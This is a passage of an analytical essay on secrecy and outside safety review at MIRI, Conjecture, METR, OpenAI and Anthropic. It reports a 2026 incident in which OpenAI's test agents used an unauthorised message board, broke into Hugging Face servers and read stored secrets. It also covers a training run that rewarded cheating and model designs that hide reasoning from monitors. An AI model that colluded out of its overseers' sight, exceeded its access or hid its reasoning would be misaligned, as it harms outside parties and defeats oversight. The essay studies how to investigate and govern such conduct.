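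Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, and the submarines presumably had some strength to spare. But when Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, the fraud had already been going on for 18 years. The loss record is therefore limited evidence that the safety programme was sound, because a programme can have a serious fault for a long time without losing a ship.

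### What other organisations could copy

The power to stop a submarine from sailing seems to have mattered most. NASA had safety offices and the nuclear weapons programme had safety committees, but neither group could reliably delay a decision. Full access to information seems to have been the second most important factor, because Livermore's reviewers and the Drell panel could not have judged a warhead from a summary. An organisation can adopt both measures without publishing its secrets. An AI company could do so with embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company), provided that they can see the evidence and report warnings to people above the team they are assessing.

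Written evidence is harder to transfer to a new field, because engineers have to know what to record. Submarine designers understand flooding well, and a standard for steel can stay valid for decades. Even so, the Navy changed its SUBSAFE requirements 37 times in eleven years before it put them in a manual. If a technology changes every few months, its developers may be certifying it against an outdated list of hazards.

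These programmes also depend on people staying for many years. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years, and the programme records the reason for every technical requirement so that a successor doesn't drop one by mistake. Even the government has difficulty keeping experienced people. Sullivan worried in 2003 that cuts would leave him short of engineers, and the National Academies expected in 2015 that within about a decade the laboratories would have nobody left who had worked on a nuclear test.

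Finally, the Navy is the only customer for its submarines. It can refuse to accept one until the paperwork is complete, and the shipyard can't sell it to anyone else. By contrast, a company that delays a product for review may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. But an only customer isn't always strict. The armed services were the only users of American nuclear weapons, and they chaired the groups responsible for reviewing weapon safety while SRAM-A stayed on alert.

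## Written confidentiality rules at three AI research organisations

Three small organisations that work on AI safety have publicly explained their secrecy rules. MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, having already listed closed research as one feature of a trustworthy AGI project. Conjecture, a start-up, wrote a policy in 2022 for handling ideas that might bring AGI sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and investigates incidents at AI companies, mostly protects confidential information that belongs to others.

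### MIRI's undisclosed research

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The year before, MIRI had begun researching an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and direct. Gradient descent is the process of repeated small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern AI models.

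Soares worried that an idea for making AI controllable might also make it more powerful. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of idea that would be harmless to publish. It calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster. His other example, probability theory, can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought it could take a very long time to find out.

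He also had practical reasons, since MIRI was in a hurry and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced their contents to a few equations.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers, himself included, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. The new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues and assess its dangers before anyone made it public, an arrangement similar to the one Oppenheimer made with Groves at Los Alamos.

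Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, get less outside criticism, and give less help to other researchers.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research. Most of MIRI's other work also remained undisclosed by default, and MIRI warned that its published work was unrepresentative. The trouble with donors seems to have been mild, since Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million that year.

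Secrecy meant that people learned less from the failure, though it probably didn't cause it, since the project was unusually ambitious and plenty of open research fails too. If the work had been published, a mathematician elsewhere might have been able to tell Soares whether the theory was wrong, and other researchers might have avoided the same dead end. Publishing a failed method would usually help rivals less than publishing a successful one, but the colleagues who still hoped to rescue this one had some reason to keep it private.

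### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor (2021), a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes its secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that the project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

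Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, but was told that serious public discussion of the question would make AGI arrive sooner. She found it hard even to discuss the pressure to stay quiet, because the restrictions discouraged talk about the institution.

Taylor had left before Soares announced the 2018 policy, so her account doesn't show how that policy worked. She describes researchers who knew almost nothing about their colleagues' work, whereas Soares wanted to keep ideas inside MIRI so that researchers could share them more freely with each other. Both accounts could be accurate if people talked openly within each project and hardly at all between projects. The executive could then connect two researchers only by recognising that their work was related, which is difficult for someone who isn't working on either project. The 9/11 Commission had raised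 a similar objection to need-to-know.

Much of the argument that followed was about Taylor's health. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and thought the atmosphere had contributed, since people around her treated even a blog post as something that might help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a circle of MIRI critics she had belonged to, though he said he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) and reported that readers had voted his comment far above her original post. Even if his explanation of her illness were correct, it would not show that she was wrong about the instruction not to ask.

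Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute the secrecy rule. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, found the internal secrecy the most worrying part of Taylor's account. Kosoy accepted that only some employees might need to know certain secrets but thought it very extreme to make colleagues go through an intermediary. Another commenter pointed out that people in classified government work live with such rules all the time. Those people usually also have inspectors from outside their own organisation, whereas the only recourse Taylor describes is an executive.

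### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", here meaning information that would help someone build AGI sooner. It explicitly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation. This limit is valuable because secrecy about the Leningrad accident protected the reactor designers' reputations.

Conjecture counts code, techniques and theories that make training faster as infohazards. It also counts the news that it is using, or is even interested in, a published technique for this purpose, because that might lead other people to try it.

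The policy has three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, although the list can include outsiders. Private information is open to one or more groups, such as the whole company or another research organisation. Anyone may know public information. For each secret or private project, staff keep an access document that records who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more widely.

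The project's leader chose its secrecy level together with the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Making a project less secret was much harder. A secret project could become private only if Leahy and everyone on the project agreed. To make it public, all the members had to agree again, and so did a strong majority of trusted outside advisers.

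Any member could propose telling someone new. The member first spoke to the project's leader and then gave everyone else on the project a chance to object. If anyone objected, the coordinator decided. He could also veto a unanimous choice, but was supposed to do so only if he had private information about why it was a bad idea.

*Internal Infohazard Policy*, a longer version that Conjecture posted on a forum, explains the need for strict lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% at 90%. Conjecture concludes that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That follows from the lower figures, but at 99% the secrets would probably stay safe, and the company had no measurements of which figure was realistic.

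Parts of the policy would suit a safety programme. It encourages employees to report their own mistakes quickly and promises not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith. Conjecture also planned to discuss the rules with all staff every three months. It recognised that secrecy could isolate people whose friends were mostly their colleagues, and that an isolated employee was more likely to leak. It considered giving people at least some work they could talk about, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project.

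Other parts would make checking harder. Staff were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible and keep it out of messages and documents. This leaves fewer copies to leak, but a later reviewer might find little to examine. The Navy, by contrast, insists on signed records. Leahy also decided whether a leak was intentional, and an intentional leak meant dismissal. If he was the suspect, the next person in the line of succession would decide, possibly with outside help.

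### Criticisms of Conjecture's policy

The first commenter, from Lightcone, which runs the forum, worried that Conjecture would move too slowly. Requiring everyone's agreement lets one person hold up a decision, and consulting outsiders can turn a few days into months. The commenter suggested giving the coordinator two days to answer a request to add someone to a secret project and five working days to give an opinion on changing a project's level. Without these deadlines, researchers might put off asking for help because they expected a long wait.

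The same commenter thought that Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, because he would have no one to discuss them all with. A second person with full access would have helped, and would also have known enough to disagree with him, but would not have been an independent reviewer if they still reported to him.

Another reader noticed that a project becomes harder to open as more people learn about it, because each of them gains a veto. This is backwards, since a secret that many people know is usually less worth guarding. Someone else complained that the document explains how to handle dangerous ideas but offers only a short list of examples to help people recognise them.

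### METR's six levels

METR has a different reason for secrecy. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how the companies used them. Companies would be unlikely to give this access to an evaluator that might share what it learned with their competitors.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The name of each document and chat channel starts with its level, so staff don't have to remember it. Most of METR's own methods are open to its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it, or which company made it.

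METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for each unreleased model. Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only staff working on the evaluation can run the model or read its answers. They also work on a separate secret copy of METR's analysis code so that their colleagues can't infer anything from the changes.

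New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns against confirming that it does *not* have access to a model. If an evaluator denies testing two companies' models and then declines to comment on a third, the listener can guess that it has tested the third. Other common mistakes include putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a screen outside a meeting room, and betting on a public prediction market about something the employee may know from work.

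These rules limit what METR's staff can say about risk. Staff may report that one company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside METR's official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having some ability. Such a statement might answer a worried official's question, but it might also reveal what METR had seen in a secret test. METR can still decide to make the statement as an organisation.

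METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, and staff review each one. They can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR praises people who handle secrets carefully. This applies a habit of safety discipline to secrecy. If someone leaves a codename beside a company's name on a whiteboard and no visitor sees it, the team can learn from the mistake before it does any damage. The method depends on staff admitting their mistakes, and people may stay quiet if they expect security officials to overreact, as Teixeira's supervisors did. METR has not published the log, so outsiders can't tell how many slips it contains or whether they have become rarer.

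### METR's security incidents

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its systems. In one, a researcher was running AI agents in March 2026 on a personal cloud server that was open to the internet but was supposed to require a login. The researcher had built the app with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login requirement. An attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for its access key, a code that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models, which the models' developer had been giving METR for free.

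METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing power and produce strange errors, so the unusual activity looked fairly normal. Not every user of its usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding the usage limit. Because METR wasn't paying, it received no bill and had no spending limit.

The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so METR's internal barriers probably limited the damage. The barriers worked less well in May. Attackers were searching METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently to make money and perhaps to get access to advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally left open a route from its public website to a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but some sensitive results had been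 stored there by mistake, so rules restricting access to the correct database couldn't protect them.

An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which closed the route and paid a reward. METR had already taken the route offline once, when it learned of the attacks, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. The attackers had briefly tested the route, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen private data.

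METR treated both incidents as near misses. It hired a head of security, introduced reviews for apps that researchers want to put online, added spending alerts where it could, and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Before publishing its account of the incidents, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. The published version still contains enough detail for other small organisations to check whether they have made the same mistakes.

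### A finding that is both a warning and a clue

Suppose a researcher discovers that a training method makes a model learn twice as fast but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. Companies that already use the method urgently need a warning, but others who hear it might ignore the danger and try the method for the speed.

MIRI's 2018 policy would have let the researcher tell colleagues before working out whether the idea was safe to publish. Under the arrangement Taylor described, the researcher would have gone to an executive, who would have chosen which colleagues to involve. Telling outsiders required an explicit decision. A specific safety benefit could justify one, and warning companies already using the method would be a good example. Soares does not say who would decide, but he mentions sharing some findings only with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams, so MIRI could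 have warned a few people without publishing.

Conjecture's policy is clearer. A technique that speeds up training counts as an infohazard, so the project would start as secret, and only Leahy and the members on its list could know about it. Members could add an engineer at an affected company, and Leahy would settle any disagreement. They could also agree on a sentence to share more widely, much as the 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to separate a finding from its source. But the sentence would have to identify the method to be useful, and that alone could make others curious about it. To publish, every member, Leahy and most of the outside advisers would have to agree. Conjecture told staff that the time the process took was "a feature and not a bug", and it had no faster procedure for urgent warnings.

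At METR, how freely researchers could share the finding would depend largely on where it came from. If they made it with METR's own methods and a public model, they could discuss it fairly widely inside the organisation and might well publish it. If they made it while testing playful-panda, only the people on that evaluation could see the evidence. They could presumably tell playful-panda's developer, but METR's public rules don't specify who could decide to warn a second company that used the same method. METR would probably need the first company's permission, and that company might not want to tell a competitor how to train a model twice as fast.

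## OpenAI: project clearances and the dismissal of three safety researchers

In 2026, several safety researchers at OpenAI worried that new model designs could make AI more capable while hiding more of its reasoning. Those designs were among the company's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI dismissed three of the researchers that autumn. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, and they say this was a pretext.

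### Information tenting

Since at least 2024, OpenAI had used a system known as "tenting", in which only people cleared for a project could see its code and data or talk about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report from July 2025. The system applied to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff could discuss the project, then codenamed "Strawberry", only with colleagues who had clearance for it.

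The main worry was espionage. US officials had warned AI companies that foreign states, particularly China, were trying to steal their technology. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said that no specific incident had prompted the changes. It had accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Tenting does little to prevent that, because anyone can collect answers from a public product. It is more useful against a planted or careless employee who might give away an unreleased method.

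Tenting also slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One insider said "you either had everything or nothing", although OpenAI later became better at giving people access to the specific things they needed. These complaints come from unnamed people and include no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

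In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one team at OpenAI noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures in late August and had not blamed tenting. As with the CIA's cables about Mihdhar, some people in the organisation had seen a warning, but nobody made sure it reached those who had to act.

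OpenAI's leaders agreed to let METR investigate, but people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact with the investigators.

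METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. They also had to leave out the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training and most of their later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

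METR had recently argued that an independent investigation should go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outsiders to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepted that this might take months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's own report found that one training run had rewarded elaborate forms of cheating, but METR's terms did not include checking this.

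Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, initially had two days on site. They worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of about 1,300. The extra data changed their understanding. For example, they had thought a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, but learned on the last visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

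OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with the companies it investigates.

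The terms were still better than those METR had accepted in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published results (METR, 2026). In August OpenAI could remove confidential details and suggest changes, but METR decided what to conclude. Critics mostly objected that nobody outside OpenAI had examined certain questions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they asked why OpenAI's security and monitoring had not been better, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

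### Why architecture is the hard case

The investigators worked out why agents had joined the attack largely by reading the reasoning the agents had written down. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. People can read these steps, or have another model read them, to look for signs of cheating or deception.

Whether this works depends on the model's architecture. A typical language model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each word it writes. To reason through a longer sequence of steps, it has to write some of them down and build on what it has written. The scratchpad is therefore part of how the model solves the problem, although it can be incomplete or misleading. A different architecture could feed the model's internal numbers back into further rounds of calculation, letting it reason for much longer before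 it wrote anything. A monitor would then see only occasional notes. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

Mikita Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving readable reasoning. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In summer 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid opaque designs, and Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

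A description of a new architecture could help a competitor build a stronger model, but a safety researcher could also learn from it that a monitoring method is about to stop working. As with other algorithmic secrets, reviewers can't be made to forget the design once they have learned it.

A company could keep the design secret but publish its effect on monitoring. OpenAI has released tests of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning to detect what the model is doing. If a new model scored much worse than the last one, outsiders would be warned without learning the design. But such a test needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the company has spent a great deal on the design. The test also may not catch a model that writes plausible explanations while doing the important reasoning elsewhere. If companies promised each other to avoid opaque architectures, somebody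 would have to inspect the architectures to verify this. A small group of cleared reviewers could do so, as the two American weapons laboratories do for each other's warheads, though the companies would have to trust the reviewers not to carry ideas between them.

### The Astra leak and the dismissals

The dispute over architecture became public on 1 September, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the Hindustan Times article, the story claimed that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and warned that companies might start racing to develop models that nobody could monitor.

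OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. Later that month, the company's security team questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others about the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

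On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise about outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI strongly agreed with these recommendations, so the dispute is about why it dismissed the researchers.

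OpenAI's research leaders issued the company's fullest statement the next day, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints it. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that they forgive good-faith mistakes and that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

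The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation for the dismissals. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he objected that "talking to METR was my job" and complained that nobody had told him what he had said wrong or put the reason in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

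Wang's case had little to do with METR. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, but the article doesn't further explain what Wang had done wrong.

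### What each side has shown

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled or said who received it. It also has not shown that any of them was the source for The Information's story. Greenblatt denies having been the source, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say little about former employees, but without these details outsiders cannot judge whether a warning would have been enough.

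The researchers have not shown that their advocacy caused the dismissals either. They were prominent critics, and OpenAI dismissed them soon after they argued about monitoring and METR's access. But people who worked closely with outsiders on sensitive subjects were also the most likely to come up in a leak investigation, whatever their opinions. thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, mentions another reason for suspicion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose plan for locked-down laboratories would have made OpenAI far more secretive, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext too, after he took security concerns to the board. That earlier dispute might make the researchers' account more believable, but it is weak evidence about what happened in 2026.

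The disappearing messages make the matter harder to settle, because the lost records might have proved the company right or cleared the researchers. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this work, though it did not dismiss the researchers for that alone. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they leave less for a thief to find on a stolen phone. If OpenAI had given its staff an approved channel for talking to METR, with a log that both organisations could check, the messages might have resolved the dispute.

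The three researchers also claim that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He presumably heard this from friends who sympathised with him. Nobody has published a survey or a count of reports before and after the dismissals. OpenAI denies that it discourages criticism. Current employees have said little in public, which could mean that they are afraid, that they accept the company's explanation, or that their lawyers advised them to stay quiet.

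The claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees know that OpenAI dismissed the researchers over their handling of information, but not exactly which actions led to the dismissals. A cautious employee might avoid METR altogether, much as the FBI analyst Jane excluded an agent from the search for Mihdhar because she thought the wall was stricter than it was. The letter included a request that OpenAI state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect secrets, since employees who have to guess what is allowed might share too much.

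### Which disclosures SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects AI employees who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as the three researchers probably were. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses this definition to help decide which risks it will assess.

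The protection also applies only when the employee tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover telling an outside researcher, even one who works for an evaluator that the company has invited in. SB 53 does not prohibit employees from talking to METR, but those conversations are still subject to the company's confidentiality rules and whatever permission it has given.

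SB 53 would therefore give the researchers little help with their messages to Greenblatt. It might protect concerns they raised with managers inside OpenAI, but a court would first have to decide whether those concerns were specific enough. "This model is escaping our controls and could cause a disaster" fits the act fairly well. A warning that the next generation of designs may be hard to monitor is much less certain to qualify, although it could be more useful because there is still time to change the design. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

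The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the company's response, and share reports with directors at least every quarter. This could help with upward secrecy, but it is a poor substitute for outside expertise because a government lawyer or company director may not be able to judge a technical warning about architecture. The attorney general can at least force a company to respond. California sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

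### Terms for four embedded assessors

OpenAI kept working with METR after dismissing the researchers, who had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations. OpenAI said that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

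| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through trial and reward | One run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 |
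| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The assessors will see material that the public cannot. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will follow models through training, testing and use inside the company. METR can choose what to look for within the training run and examine partly trained versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

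Goodfire is the least like an independent reviewer, because its main audience is the OpenAI staff whose models it is helping improve. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

OpenAI controls much of the contact between assessors and its staff. Apollo's team may have substantive conversations with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports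 that Transluce is also limited to researchers OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

Apollo cannot publish something it learned in a conversation unless it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. This rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken remark by one engineer, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact that only its own records could prove. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can also use what an employee told it to decide where to look next, which may often be more valuable than a quotation.

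OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report would reveal an unfixed vulnerability to attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that OpenAI's tests overlook deception, since other companies may have the same gap and would want to know.

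Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so under this rule METR could not have published most of what it found in August. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

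Transluce does have a way to bypass the managers it is assessing. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Whether this works will depend on the committee. The classified warnings about the SRAM-A missile also reached officials who could have acted, but the missile stayed on alert for sixteen years.

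### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx, and the published engagements are short or confined to particular questions. Mowshowitz adds in thezvi that none of these engagements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers the assessments worthwhile but thinks they fall well short of the pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

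Giving assessors access to Slack would probably matter more than it seems. One OpenAI team had seen the first signs of the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders dealing with the security incident in July did not know this. An assessor who could search staff messages might have connected the two, while one limited to a list of approved contacts would have had to know which team to ask.

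OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of the pilots as a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised something else two months earlier.

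"Employee-like" is also a vague standard at a company that restricts information by project, in "tents". An ordinary employee may know nothing about an unreleased model's architecture, so an assessor with the same access would know nothing about it either. In October METR proposed a more useful comparison, quoted by Mother Jones. It said an assessor should have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Someone studying whether a model's reasoning is still readable would then need to know at least the relevant part of its design. OpenAI isn't the only company that finds this difficult, since Anthropic's terms for METR exclude model architectures from the information its staff should share.

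By early December, Apollo was unhappy with the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine testing and internal use as well. OpenAI had described the work as having two stages, so it may still intend to widen the scope. If the scope stays the same, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, but Apollo's agreement allows it to tell the public why.

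## Anthropic: review before internal use and evaluators with staff-like access

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried two new kinds of review in 2026. In February, a small group of its staff had a day to test a powerful new model before the rest of the company could use it. In October, six METR employees got roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, more than OpenAI offered its four assessors a month later. Anthropic had already been keeping some of its technical secrets from most of its staff since 2023.

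### What Anthropic keeps in compartments

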